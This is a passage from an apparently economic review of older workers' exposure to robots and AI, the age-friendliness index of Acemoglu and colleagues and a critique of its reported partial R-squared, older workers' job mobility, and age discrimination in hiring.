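The newest measure of exposure to robots covers what robots might eventually do as well as what they do now. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. They had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, from manual dexterity to written comprehension. An ability's robotics score is the sum of its 16 ratings, and an occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability.

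Suppose manual dexterity has a robotics score of 10 and oral expression a score of 3. An occupation that gives dexterity three times the weight of oral expression has an exposure of (3 × 10 + 1 × 3) / 4, or 8.25. If the weights are reversed, the exposure is 4.75. Sartor and colleagues then rescale the results so the average occupation scores zero.

Exposure is highest in construction, farming, transport and production, and lowest in jobs such as university teaching and telemarketing. It is also higher in occupations with lower pay, lower educational requirements and fewer women. Sartor and colleagues break the results down by sex and race but not by age, so they don't show directly whether older workers are more exposed.

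Robotics exposure is high in physical work, so judging by the physical scores, older Americans are probably slightly less exposed than people in mid-career, and older Europeans slightly more. This is an inference from averages, and some occupations don't fit it. Transit and intercity bus drivers are among the 20 most exposed of the 774 occupations, and 48 percent of them are 55 or over, according to Athens CEO's *Nearly 1 in 4 Workers Is Over 55* (2026).

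Measuring exposure by industry could also change the answer. Most industrial robots are in manufacturing, and AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, reports that workers aged 50 and over make up a larger share of the workforce there than in many other industries. An older accountant at a car manufacturer, for example, counts as exposed in a study of industries but not in a study of occupations.

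None of these measures shows whether robots would harm workers. Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on what physical automation could affect, and it does not account for cost, safety rules or the limits of current machines. A robot that lifts patients might replace a 60-year-old care aide, or it might let the aide keep working until 67.

### Artificial intelligence

Exposure to AI differs mainly between workers in their twenties and everyone older. The Center for Retirement Research found that American employees near retirement are, on average, about as exposed as those in mid-career. Its exposure index runs from 0 (miners who bolt tunnel roofs) to 100 (web designers) and combines three earlier measures: how many of a job's tasks language models could speed up substantially, how many suit machine learning, and how well AI can reproduce the abilities the job requires.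 The averages exclude the self-employed, including many farmers.

British estimates are similar but more detailed. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked nine language models to judge how much generative AI could speed up 44 work activities in 25 occupation groups. They then weighted each activity by how important 5,784 British workers said it was in their jobs. Physical strength and stamina ranked last under all nine models, while reading and writing long documents ranked near the top.

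Henseke and colleagues ranked workers from least to most exposed. On average, people in their thirties, forties and fifties ranked 6.9 to 7.8 percentile points above people in their twenties, while those aged 60 to 65 ranked only 5.0 points above them. The gap by education was again larger than the gap by age, with graduates ranking 25.3 points above people whose highest qualification was at secondary level.

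The ranking of jobs by exposure is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on which language model produced the scores, but the ranking varied much less between models.

Workers in the British data reported the importance of their own tasks, so Henseke and colleagues could compare people of different ages in the same occupation, which O\*NET doesn't allow. They found no clear age differences in exposure. This is some evidence against the idea that young people are more exposed because they do the more automatable parts of a job. But the 44 activities are broad and account for only about a third of working hours. For example, a junior employee who reports "writing long documents" could be drafting routine reports, while a senior one could be negotiating a contract.

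### Jobs that AI may complement

Two jobs with the same exposure can have very different prospects if AI replaces the worker in one and assists the worker in the other. Pizzinelli and Tavares try to separate these cases by adding a measure of complementarity, meaning how likely it is that a person will stay in charge while using AI. It draws on six features of a job:

- contact with the public and other people in person
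- personal responsibility for mistakes
- the importance of the work for health and safety
- the physical setting
- independent decisions and unstructured tasks
- the education and training required

Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have similar exposure because all three jobs involve finding information and understanding complicated texts. Complementarity is lowest for legal assistants, higher for lawyers, since clients want a person to be responsible for the advice, and highest for judges.

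Pizzinelli and Tavares divide occupations at the median of each measure, AI exposure and complementarity. They expect occupations with high exposure and high complementarity to benefit from AI, while those with high exposure and low complementarity face more risk of replacement. Among both graduates and non-graduates, workers aged 55 and over are more likely than younger workers to be in the group expected to benefit. This likelihood rises most steeply with age for graduates, especially during their twenties and thirties. The main results are for men, but the pattern also holds for women.

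Older workers' advantage is smaller when education isn't held constant, because younger workers are more likely to have the qualifications that lead to complementary jobs. Many of them haven't reached those jobs yet. In 2023, 47 percent of men aged 25 to 34 had at least a two-year college degree, compared with 44 percent of those aged 55 to 69. Among women, the figures were 57 and 47 percent.

Promotion also explains part of the pattern. Senior posts usually involve more responsibility and more independent decisions, both of which raise the complementarity score. An older manager may score well because of thirty years of promotions, without being any better at using AI than a new graduate. The measure also depends on employers and clients still wanting a person in charge. If they became comfortable with AI handling more legal work on its own, a lawyer's position would look more like a legal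 assistant's.

### Why the answer depends on the technology

Occupations that are more exposed to robots tend to be less exposed to AI. Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 broad groups of occupations by exposure to each technology and found a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean the rankings were exactly reversed. Construction and mining jobs were the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that language models could in principle help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative ones, but cannot do physical farm work.

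Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored 754 US occupations on 21 unpleasant or restrictive conditions, including hazards, outdoor work, repetition and lack of control over tasks. Occupations more exposed to AI had better conditions. Within broad occupational groups, conditions were 0.35 standard deviations less unpleasant for each standard deviation increase in exposure to language models.

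Most of this link disappeared when Yu compared occupations with similar physical demands (climbing, kneeling, bending and standing). In the 736 occupations with complete data, the difference fell from 0.34 to 0.09 standard deviations. When Yu also accounted for pay, education and training, it stayed about the same but was no longer clearly different from zero. With another measure of AI exposure, a difference of 0.19 remained. So a high AI exposure score largely indicates that a job isn't physical, though it may also reflect other working conditions.

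A small difference in how physical their jobs are can make the same age group look safer from one technology and more exposed to another. If older workers hold slightly lighter jobs, they will tend to be less exposed to robots and more exposed to AI, even if they adapt to both just as well as younger workers do. In Europe, where older workers hold slightly heavier jobs, the expected pattern is the reverse.

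Physically lighter jobs aren't always more exposed to AI. Americans aged 65 to 74 have jobs that are noticeably less physical than those of Americans aged 50 to 64, but the cognitive demands are almost the same. In Britain, AI exposure falls a little after 60. A lighter job can be part-time work at a shop counter or professional work at a desk, and AI can do much less of the shop work.

The table gives the direction of the age difference for each measure. The entry for robots is an inference from physical demands.

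| Technology | Measure | Country | Are older workers more exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation | Share in routine manual jobs (OECD) | 26 European countries | Yes, 14% more likely at 55–64 than at 25–34 |
| Routine automation | Routine manual tasks (Cole and colleagues) | United States | Generally less, especially white workers |
| Routine automation | Routine cognitive tasks (Cole and colleagues) | United States | Women more, men less |
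| Robots | Link between robot capabilities and job abilities (Sartor and colleagues) | United States | Probably slightly less than in mid-career |
| AI | Combined exposure index (Center for Retirement Research) | United States | About the same as in mid-career |
| AI | Generative AI exposure rank (Henseke and colleagues) | Britain | More at 60–65 than in the twenties, slightly less than at 30–59 |
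| AI as a complement | High exposure and high complementarity (Pizzinelli and Tavares) | United States | More likely to be in these jobs than younger workers with similar education |

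## How much of the older share does comparative advantage explain?

The small age gaps in physical demands suggest that comparative advantage has only a weak influence on which occupations older workers are in. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring 299 US occupations with their age-friendliness index (AFI) and comparing the scores with each occupation's share of workers aged 50 to 74 in 1990. Occupations with higher scores had larger shares of older workers, as comparative advantage would predict, but the scores explain only about 1 percent of the variation in those shares.

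Comparative advantage as a whole could explain more than that, because the AFI measures it only indirectly. To judge how much more, we need to know how the index works.

### How the index works

The AFI measures how similar an occupation's description is to a definition of an age-friendly job. This is difficult because the two texts can use different words for the same idea. O\*NET rates occupations on "stamina", for example, while the economists' definition of physical demands includes "endurance" but not "stamina".

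They dealt with this by using Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn each of the 17,048 tasks and attributes in O\*NET into a vector.
2. Average these vectors for each occupation, giving more weight to the items that matter more in that occupation.
3. Turn the definitions of nine job features into vectors and average them, using weights based on what older workers value.
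4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the occupation's vector, X, and the age-friendliness vector, D.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

- AFI = (X · D) / (|X| × |D|)

The numerator is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths.

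Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for physical effort and one for control over one's time. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning. A bricklayer's job might be (0.8, 0.2) and an insurance adjuster's (0.1, 0.7). If the age-friendliness vector is (−0.6, 0.8), the bricklayer's job scores −0.39 and the adjuster's 0.71. Real scores are closer together, with most occupations between about 0.1 and 0.4.

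The nine features are flexible schedules, telecommuting, physical demands, pace, autonomy, paid time off, teamwork, training and meaningful work. Their weights come from Maestas and colleagues' research on how much pay workers would give up for each one. For each feature, Acemoglu and colleagues averaged an absolute weight, which is how much pay older workers would give up, and a relative weight, which is how much more workers aged 62 and over would give up than workers aged 25 to 34.

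Setting one's own schedule, for instance, was worth 14.6 percent of pay to the older group and 7.0 percent to the younger one. Before any rescaling, that gives an absolute weight of 14.6, a relative weight of 7.6, and an average of the two of 11.1. If both groups had valued it at 14.6 percent, the relative weight would have been zero, but the average would still have been 7.3. A feature that everyone values equally gives older workers no comparative advantage, so the AFI partly measures how attractive a job is to people of any age.

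The index may also score some features in the wrong direction. A definition of physical demands that lists lifting and carrying will resemble descriptions of heavy jobs, so that resemblance should lower an occupation's score. The rankings suggest that it does. The index's treatment of teamwork is less clear. Older workers would give up much more pay than younger ones to work alone, yet when Acemoglu and colleagues defined age-friendly work for a survey, they listed working in teams as an advantage.

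Acemoglu and colleagues also built one index from Hudomiet and colleagues' survey and another from the text method alone, and found all the versions highly correlated. The results therefore probably don't depend much on any one set of weights. The versions may also be correlated because they all mostly measure the same broad difference between office work and manual work.

### High-scoring and low-scoring jobs

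In 2020, the most age-friendly occupations included guides, ticket agents, receptionists, secretaries, proofreaders and insurance adjusters. Concrete and cement workers ranked last in both 1990 and 2020, and carpenters, masons and painters were in the bottom ten in both years. *Age-Friendly Jobs on the Rise, and Not Just for Older Workers*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, ranks finance, insurance and real estate as the most age-friendly of 13 industries and construction as the least, with agriculture and manufacturing next lowest.

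High-scoring jobs differ from low-scoring ones in communication, hazards and recognition as well as physical effort. On O\*NET's scale from 0 to 1, communication averages 0.761 in the top quarter of jobs and 0.548 in the bottom quarter. Job hazards average 0.109 in the top quarter and 0.310 in the bottom. Recognition, which covers prestige and chances of advancement, averages 0.491 in the top quarter and 0.276 in the bottom.

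Some rankings are odd. Baggage porters came third and refuse collectors tenth in 1990, though both jobs involve a lot of lifting. Chemists were in the bottom ten in 2020. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on O\*NET's wording, so it would be biased if the database used more physical language for construction than for nursing.

Occupations with low age-friendliness scores don't always have young workforces either. Tool and die makers, who make the metal tools used in factories, were in the bottom ten in both years. But *Sorting Into Jobs and Labor Supply and Demand at Older Ages* (Angrisani, Kapteyn and Meijer, 2019) reports that 56 percent of them were 50 or over in 2016, making theirs one of the ten oldest occupations in the country. Farmers and ranchers were the oldest of all, at 64 percent, despite working in the second least age-friendly industry. Bus drivers fit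 the theory better. They ranked seventh for age-friendliness in 1990, and 60 percent of bus and ambulance drivers were 50 or over in 2016.

### Do people agree with the rankings?

Acemoglu and colleagues checked the index against the opinions of 210 people. They recruited 112 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 58 among London Business School students and 40 through social media. The survey covered 30 occupations, three from each tenth of the AFI ranking. Each participant rated ten of them, one from each tenth, for age-friendliness on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers discarded anyone who failed an attention check or rated professional athletes above 4.

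The average ratings put the occupations in much the same order as the AFI, with a rank correlation of 0.829 (1 would mean identical rankings). Individual answers agreed less closely. They differed from the AFI's ranking by an average of 2.2 places out of ten, while random answers would differ by 3.3. About 45 percent were within one place, compared with 28 percent for random answers.

This is good evidence that the AFI matches what people generally consider age-friendly work. But participants worked from a definition that ruled out heavy physical work and favoured flexible hours and autonomy, so some agreement was to be expected. None of the three recruitment channels targeted older workers, and no participant had to say which jobs they would take.

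### The 1990 test

If the AFI captures comparative advantage, older workers should be more common in high-scoring occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to the 1990 data:

- older share = a + b × AFI + controls

Without controls, b is 0.144, so a 0.1 higher AFI goes with an older share 1.4 percentage points higher. With controls for the shares of women and graduates, the average wage and the mix of industries, b is 0.225, so the same difference in AFI goes with an older share 2.3 points higher.

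These differences are modest. People aged 50 to 74 made up about 20 percent of all workers in 1990, so an AFI higher by 0.1 would raise their share of an average occupation to between 21.4 and 22.3 percent. Raising the AFI from 0.1 to 0.4, which covers most of the range, would add 4 to 7 percentage points. In the Roy model with θ = 2, a 0.1 difference has the same effect as raising older workers' relative productivity in an occupation by 4 to 7 percent.

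The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for a 0.1 difference runs from 0.0 to 2.9 points without controls and from 0.5 to 4.0 points with all of them. The data are therefore consistent with a small effect, and the estimate without controls only just excludes zero.

Without controls, the correlation between the AFI and the older share is about 0.10, far below the 0.83 between the AFI and the survey ratings. People broadly agree on which jobs would suit older workers, but their views only weakly predict which jobs older workers hold.

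Industry is a better predictor. Adding the industry mix raises the share of variation explained from about 2 percent to 16 percent. An occupation found only in construction would have an older share 8.5 points lower than an otherwise similar one found only in agriculture, the baseline industry. The difference is 10.9 points for mining and 16.4 for entertainment. Agriculture may explain why b rises when the regression includes industries. Its occupations tend to have low AFI scores but many older workers, which hides some of the link between the AFI and age in other industries.

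### The partial R-squared in the published table

The published results include a row labelled "Partial R2 of AFI", which should show how much the AFI explains of the variation that the controls do not. Across the five regressions, the values are 0.000, 0.012, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.151. The last value suggests that the AFI explains 15 percent of this remaining variation, which would make it a fairly important predictor.

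These can't be the AFI's own figures. When the AFI is the only variable, its partial R-squared must equal the ordinary R-squared, which is about 0.010, not zero. In the full regression, a partial R-squared of 0.151 would require a t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) of about 7, but the published coefficient and standard error give 2.5.

The figures do match what the controls add once the AFI is already in the regression. This can be checked from the published adjusted R-squared, a version of R-squared that includes a penalty for each extra variable. With n occupations and k variables, the ordinary R-squared is:

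- R² = 1 − (1 − adjusted R²) × (n − k − 1) / (n − 1)

The AFI alone has an adjusted R-squared of 0.007, which gives an R-squared of 0.0103. The full regression has 16 variables and an adjusted R-squared of 0.112, which gives 0.1597. The controls therefore explain this share of what the AFI leaves over:

- (0.1597 − 0.0103) / (1 − 0.0103) = 0.151

The AFI's own partial R-squared is approximately t² / (t² + n − k − 1). In the full regression, that is 6.11 / (6.11 + 282), or 0.021. The table gives this calculation for all five regressions. Only the AFI coefficients and the printed partial R-squared come directly from Acemoglu and colleagues.

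| Variables | AFI coefficient | R-squared | Printed "partial R2 of AFI" | Partial R-squared of the controls | Partial R-squared of the AFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFI alone | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Plus share of women | 0.180 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Plus share of graduates | 0.184 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Plus hourly wage | 0.179 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
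| Plus industry mix | 0.225 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.021 |

The last column is approximate because the published standard errors allow for older shares varying more in some occupations than in others. In the first row, for example, the exact value is 0.010 rather than 0.013. The mismatch in the third row is within rounding error.

The AFI explains between 1 and 2 percent of the variation, with or without controls. In the full regression, the controls alone would explain about 14 percent, and adding the AFI raises that to 16 percent.

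The same row appears in the preprint and the journal article, and the rows for narrower age groups follow the same pattern. It seems to be a labelling mistake, and it doesn't undermine the economists' conclusions, since they describe the AFI's partial R-squared as typically low. But quoting 0.151 as the AFI's contribution overstates it about sevenfold.

### Ages 50 to 64 and 65 to 74

Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the regressions for two narrower age groups. The ranges in the last column are again approximations from the t-statistics.

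| Age group | AFI coefficient, no controls | AFI coefficient, all controls | Partial R-squared of the AFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64 | 0.073 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.175 | 0.5% to 2.2% |
| 65–74 | 0.069 | 0.050 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.9% to 2.9% |

The two coefficients in each column add up to roughly the coefficient for everyone aged 50 to 74, so without controls, nearly half of the link comes from people aged 65 to 74, although far fewer people work at those ages. Survivor selection could produce this pattern, because lighter jobs tend to score higher.

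With all the controls, the link is clear only for people aged 50 to 64. Comparative advantage might explain it, but so might promotion. The ten most age-friendly occupations of 1990 included financial managers, production supervisors and supervisors of transport workers. People usually need years of experience to reach such jobs, so the AFI could predict the older share even if the work suited a 35-year-old equally well.

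### What the index leaves out

The other 98 or 99 percent of the variation includes everything that the AFI doesn't measure, and some of that could be comparative advantage.

The AFI's most important omission is probably productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues intend the index to reflect both what older workers are relatively good at and what they relatively dislike, but its weights come only from willingness to pay. In 2016, 55 percent of tax preparers were 50 or over. An experienced preparer may be much better than a new one at spotting a suspicious claim, and that advantage could keep people in the job at 60. The AFI would capture it only if the job also happened to have the features older workers prefer.

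O\*NET also doesn't capture differences between employers. It has no category for benefits such as paid leave, and its single description of office managers covers both those who choose their own hours and those who can't. If older office managers cluster at flexible employers, comparative advantage affects which employers they work for but not the occupation's older share.

Another problem is that the 1990 scores are extrapolated from later releases. Acemoglu and colleagues tested several methods on held-back data and chose the one that did best, but errors still grow the further back the estimates go. Suppose an item scores 0.40 in 2002 and 0.42 in 2006. A straight line through those scores gives 0.34 in 1990. If the 2006 score had been 0.43, the 1990 estimate would be 0.31, so an error of 0.01 in 2006 becomes one of 0.03 in 1990. The economists used 47 releases, which reduces this problem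 but doesn't remove it. The regressions cover only 1990, so there is no matching result for 2020, when the descriptions needed no extrapolation.

Random errors in the scores lower R-squared in a predictable way:

- measured R² = reliability × true R²

Reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that is real. If it were one half, the AFI's 1 percent would become 2 percent. For the true figure to be 50 percent, reliability would have to be only about 2 percent, which is hard to believe given the AFI's correlation of 0.83 with the survey ratings. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, that correlation implies a reliability of at least 0.69 (0.83 squared) for the 30 occupations in the survey. The 1990 scores are probably less reliable, but random error is unlikely to be the main reason for the low R-squared.

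Older workers' preferences, as the AFI measures them, therefore seem to explain very little of the age mix. The test provides much less evidence about the advantages that come from experience.

### Other predictors of the older share

Angrisani and colleagues linked O\*NET ratings to the share of workers aged 50 and over, without using an index. Occupations with more older workers tended to be less physically demanding and more cognitively demanding. The average health and cognitive ability of older workers also matched the demands of their occupations. The researchers point out that young people may choose jobs that suit them and then stay, so the match need not come from older workers changing jobs.

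They also found that an occupation's place in the age ranking can change a lot. They divided 301 occupations into three groups by older share, once in 1986 and again in 2016. Only 167 were in the same group both times, when about 100 would have been if the two rankings were unrelated. Twelve moved from the youngest group to the oldest, and 13 went the other way. Sampling error and changes in the occupations' content account for some of these moves. But we would expect more stability if the lasting features of a job determined its age mix.

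Employers' hiring practices are another possible explanation. *Occupational Age Structure and Access for Older Workers* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Hardy, 2000) used data from 1983 to 1998 and found that older people had difficulty entering occupations with steep pay rises over a career, pension benefits and heavy computer use. Older men also had less access to unionised occupations.

Steep pay rises and pensions can both make an occupation's workforce older and make the occupation harder for older people to enter. They give employees a reason to stay, and they make it expensive to hire someone who is already 58. Research by Hutchens in the 1980s and 1990s found many occupations that employed older people but rarely hired them. Hutchens argued that older people were evidently willing and able to do this work, so employers' policies were probably keeping newcomers out. That is plausible, but occupation-specific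 experience would also make a long-serving employee more valuable than a newcomer of the same age.

Rutledge, Sass and Ramos-Mercado (2015), in *How Does Occupational Access for Older Workers Differ by Education?*, updated this work with data from 1996 to 2012. They use a hiring ratio, which divides an occupation's share of newly hired older workers by its share of newly hired people aged 30 to 49. In their hypothetical example, 3 of 2,995 newly hired women aged 50 to 54 with some college education go into veterinary work, as do 24 of 20,967 aged 30 to 49. The first share is 0.88 times the second, so the older women would have roughly equal access to the occupation.

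People in their early fifties generally found work in a similar range of occupations to people aged 30 to 49. The range narrowed in the late fifties for men without college education, and mainly in the early sixties for women and men with some college. Employers hired relatively fewer older people in occupations that required active learning, numerical ability or physical skills, and relatively more in occupations where dependability mattered or the work was outdoors.

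Some of this fits comparative advantage, since fluid abilities and strength both decline with age. The result for outdoor work fits less well, because harsh conditions are typical of jobs with low AFI scores. Occupations that hired more older people paid about 6 to 7 percent less, but the gap disappeared when Rutledge and colleagues controlled for employers' practices, economic conditions and the skills involved. They also found that policies such as promoting from within mattered less than the earlier studies had found.

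Retirement can also change an occupation's older share. Sauré, Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *Occupations and retirement across countries*, studied 6,237 American men who stopped working between 1990 and 2015. On average, cement masons and concrete finishers stopped at 55.2, editors and reporters at 69.3, and barbers at 71.8. The cement masons' early retirement fits the AFI well, since concrete and cement work has the lowest score.

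Occupation alone explained about 11 percent of the variation in these men's retirement ages. Some of that is chance, because with 240 occupations, occupation would appear to explain about 4 percent even if retirement ages were random. Some occupations had as few as five retirements, so the most extreme averages are unreliable. The age mix could also affect the measured retirement age, because an occupation with many workers in their early fifties and few in their sixties will have more early departures, even if its workers are no more likely to leave at any given age than workers elsewhere.

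None of these results measures how much of the older share comparative advantage explains. They concern hiring, retirement or average job demands, and comparative advantage and employers' policies can affect all three. The 11 percent for retirement describes differences between individuals, so it can't be compared with the AFI's 1 percent, which describes differences between occupations.

### Evidence from other countries

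If inherent features of jobs matter, similar patterns should appear in countries with different pensions and employment laws, and for retirement they do. Sauré and colleagues matched the average American retirement age in each occupation to 13,696 retired men in 17 European countries and Israel. For each year later that Americans in an occupation retired, men in the same occupation in these countries retired about half a year later. The link was about as strong after accounting for education and income. American retirement ages had 62 percent as much explanatory power in this sample as in the United States.

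The AFI has had one major test abroad. *The Evolution of Age-friendly Jobs in a Rapidly Ageing Economy* (Kim, Lee and Eggleston, 2025) applies it to Korean occupations from 2000 to 2020 and finds that jobs became age-friendly more slowly than in the United States and that older Koreans were not the main beneficiaries. This supports the American finding that older workers don't necessarily end up in jobs that score high on the index, but it doesn't provide a second estimate of how much of the older share the AFI explains.

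A third of Korean workers over 62 had jobs requiring heavy physical activity, and only a little over a fifth could sit most of the time at work, according to Stanford's *In Rapidly Aging South Korea, the Economy Is Slow in Creating "Age-Friendly" Jobs*. One explanation Kim and colleagues propose is that Korean pensions are relatively low, so many older people have to work whether or not the job suits them.

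In the simple Roy model, a better pension would reduce the number of older workers by the same proportion in every occupation. But the early retirement of American cement masons suggests that people in physically demanding jobs would be quicker to leave. If so, higher pensions in Korea would lower the share of older workers in those jobs and strengthen the link between an occupation's age-friendliness and the age of its workers, even if older Koreans' skills and preferences stayed the same.

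## Why did older workers not take most of the new age-friendly jobs?

Jobs in the United States became more age-friendly between 1990 and 2020, but as in Korea, older workers were not the main beneficiaries. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the average job's age-friendliness score rose by 8 percent and that nearly three-quarters of occupations improved. Employment in occupations with above-average scores grew by 49 million. Workers aged 50 to 74 accounted for about two-thirds of all employment growth, but only 46 percent of growth in the most age-friendly quarter of occupations (15.2 million of 33.1 million added jobs).

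Changes within occupations account for 92 percent of the rise in the average age-friendliness score, so most of the improvement didn't require anyone to change occupation. The faster growth of occupations that were already age-friendly accounts for the rest.

The 49 million new age-friendly jobs include some existing jobs whose descriptions changed. Employment grew by 44 percent in occupations with above-average age-friendliness and by 21 percent in below-average ones. Because both groups grew, the first can't have gained more than the 41.5 million jobs the whole country added. At least 7.5 million of the 49 million must therefore be in occupations whose scores rose past the average. The 1990 descriptions are themselves estimates.

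### Who gained

Four in five workers were under 50 in 1990, so when existing jobs became more age-friendly, most of the people in them were under 50. Comparing 46 percent with two-thirds therefore understates how well older workers did.

Suppose 23 million of 115 million workers were over 50 in 1990 and 50.5 million of 156.5 million were in 2020, which is close to the real numbers. If age made no difference and everyone's chance of having a top-quarter job rose from 26 to 40 percent, the number of older workers in these jobs would rise by 14.2 million and the number of all workers in them by 32.7 million. Older workers would then account for 43 percent of the increase, slightly less than their actual share.

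The table shows Acemoglu and colleagues' figures for the percentage of each group in top-quarter jobs. The last two columns, calculated from those percentages, give the relative odds of being in a top-quarter job rather than any other job.

| Group | Under 50, 1990 | Under 50, 2020 | 50–74, 1990 | 50–74, 2020 | Relative odds, 1990 | Relative odds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women graduates | 25.7% | 52.2% | 23.0% | 56.2% | 0.86 | 1.17 |
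| Men graduates | 29.0% | 44.3% | 30.7% | 50.5% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Women without degrees | 33.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% | 49.0% | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Men without degrees | 17.8% | 26.0% | 20.3% | 25.9% | 1.18 | 0.99 |

In three of the four groups, older workers' odds of holding an age-friendly job rose relative to younger workers', as comparative advantage would predict if these jobs had come to suit older workers even better. Older women graduates gained most, though some of their rise from 23.0 to 56.2 percent probably comes from large occupations moving into the top quarter.

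Men without degrees are the exception. In 1990, older men in this group were more likely than younger ones to have a top-quarter job, but by 2020 they no longer were. Older men without degrees were also the largest source of growth in older employment. They made up 7.6 million (28 percent) of the 27.5 million additional workers aged 50 to 74, but accounted for only 16 percent of older workers' gains in top-quarter jobs.

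The industries older workers are in explain part of the pattern. About 18 percent of older men without degrees work in manufacturing and 15 percent in construction. Jobs in both industries became more age-friendly but fell further behind those in the most age-friendly industries. Among older women without degrees, 38 percent work in professional and related services and 17 percent in retail.

The education groups also contained different people in 1990 and 2020. In 1990, many men over 50 had become managers or supervisors without a degree. By 2020, more men with similar careers had degrees and so counted as graduates. This change could lower the figures for older men without degrees even if no individual's prospects got worse.

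### Competition from women and graduates

Many job features that older workers want also appeal to younger women and graduates. Acemoglu and colleagues report that, in experiments by Maestas and colleagues, women would give up more pay for these features than men would, and graduates more than non-graduates. If so, the age-friendliness index also measures how attractive jobs are to these groups, and they should take many of the jobs that score well.

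The jobs people held in 2020 fit this prediction. On the O\*NET scale from 0 to 1, physical demands averaged 0.168 for all workers over 50, 0.158 for women under 50 and 0.113 for graduates under 50. Graduates under 50 also had jobs that involved more communication than older workers' jobs did. These figures show that many younger people already work in the kind of job that scores high on the index, but they can't separate what people prefer from what their qualifications let them do.

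There were also far more of these competitors by 2020. Over the thirty years, employment rose by 9.1 million among women graduates under 50 and by 4.8 million among men graduates under 50.

The fact that older workers did not take most of the new age-friendly jobs is consistent with comparative advantage. If a 30-year-old accountant and a 60-year-old carpenter would each give up 30 percent of their pay to avoid lifting, both have reason to want a desk job, but the accountant is better qualified for one. Age is only one source of comparative advantage, and it may matter less than education.

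However, competition is a poor explanation for why older men without degrees lost their lead over younger ones. In the Roy model, an influx of women graduates lowers the pay for desk work, but a pay cut alone doesn't change older men's odds relative to younger men's. Younger men without degrees faced the same competitors and still caught up. Competition can explain why men without degrees fell behind graduates, but the older men's lost lead must have a cause that affected the two age groups differently.

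### Older workers change jobs less

One such cause is that older workers are less likely to change occupations. If this held them back, they should gain when their own occupation improves and miss out when the better jobs are in other occupations. That fits older men in construction and manufacturing. It also fits the gains of other older workers, since most of the rise in age-friendliness happened within occupations.

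Older workers stay longer with their employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics report *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024) shows that half of workers aged 55 to 64 had been with their employer for at least 9.6 years, compared with 2.7 years at ages 25 to 34. Only 10 percent of the older group had joined within the previous 12 months. But these figures exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because few 27-year-olds have been working long enough to have ten years with one employer. They also leave out job changes within a company, such as a warehouse worker moving into the office.

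Using monthly data for 2010–2019, Pizzinelli and Tavares found that American men aged 55 to 69 changed employers, industries and occupations less often than younger men. They were less likely to become unemployed but took longer to find work when they did. Among unemployed graduates, about 27 percent of men aged 21 to 34 found a job each month, compared with 18 percent of the older men. At those rates, the average search lasts 3.7 months for the younger men and 5.6 months for the older men.

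Pizzinelli and Tavares suggest two reasons older workers change jobs less often. Many have already reached the best-paid stage of their career, so they have little to gain from moving, and their skills may not transfer well to other work. The second reason is a form of comparative advantage, since the same skills give them an edge in their current job.

Retraining also has less time to pay off for older workers. Suppose it costs $20,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises pay by $4,000 a year. Ignoring interest, it takes five years to break even. Someone who plans to retire at 65 would therefore lose money by retraining at 61 but gain $100,000 by doing it at 35. So an older worker may stay in an occupation that no longer suits them best, which comparative advantage alone wouldn't predict.

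Acemoglu and colleagues offer this argument but do not test it. The argument is complicated by the effect lighter work can have on retirement age. If a lighter job allows someone to retire at 68 instead of 62, the six extra years of work help recoup the cost of the training.

Older men also became more mobile over roughly the same period. The share of men aged 58 to 62 still working full-time for the employer they had at 50 fell from 70 percent in 1983 to 44 percent in 2012, according to Rutledge and colleagues. So a growing reluctance to move probably isn't why older men without degrees lost their lead, though a constant reluctance could still have hurt them more as the gap between industries widened.

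### Age discrimination in hiring

Some older people do try to move, but employers turn them down. This is hard to measure from employment records because older jobseekers may differ from younger ones in skills or in the jobs they will accept. To avoid this problem, Neumark, Burn and Button (2017), in *Age Discrimination and Hiring of Older Workers*, sent fictitious applications to more than 13,000 openings in 12 US cities. Each opening received three applications that were identical except for the applicant's age (29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66). They then counted how many led to a callback for an interview.

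| Job and applicants | Callbacks, aged 29–31 | Callbacks, aged 64–66 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative jobs, women | 14.4% | 7.6% | 47% lower |
| Retail sales, women | 28.7% | 18.4% | 36% lower |
| Retail sales, men | 20.9% | 14.7% | 30% lower |

At these rates, a woman of about 65 would need to apply for 13 administrative jobs to expect one callback, compared with seven for a woman of about 30. Women of about 50 fell between the two. Older men applying for security guard and janitor jobs also tended to get fewer callbacks than younger men, but the pattern was less consistent and some of the differences could be due to chance.

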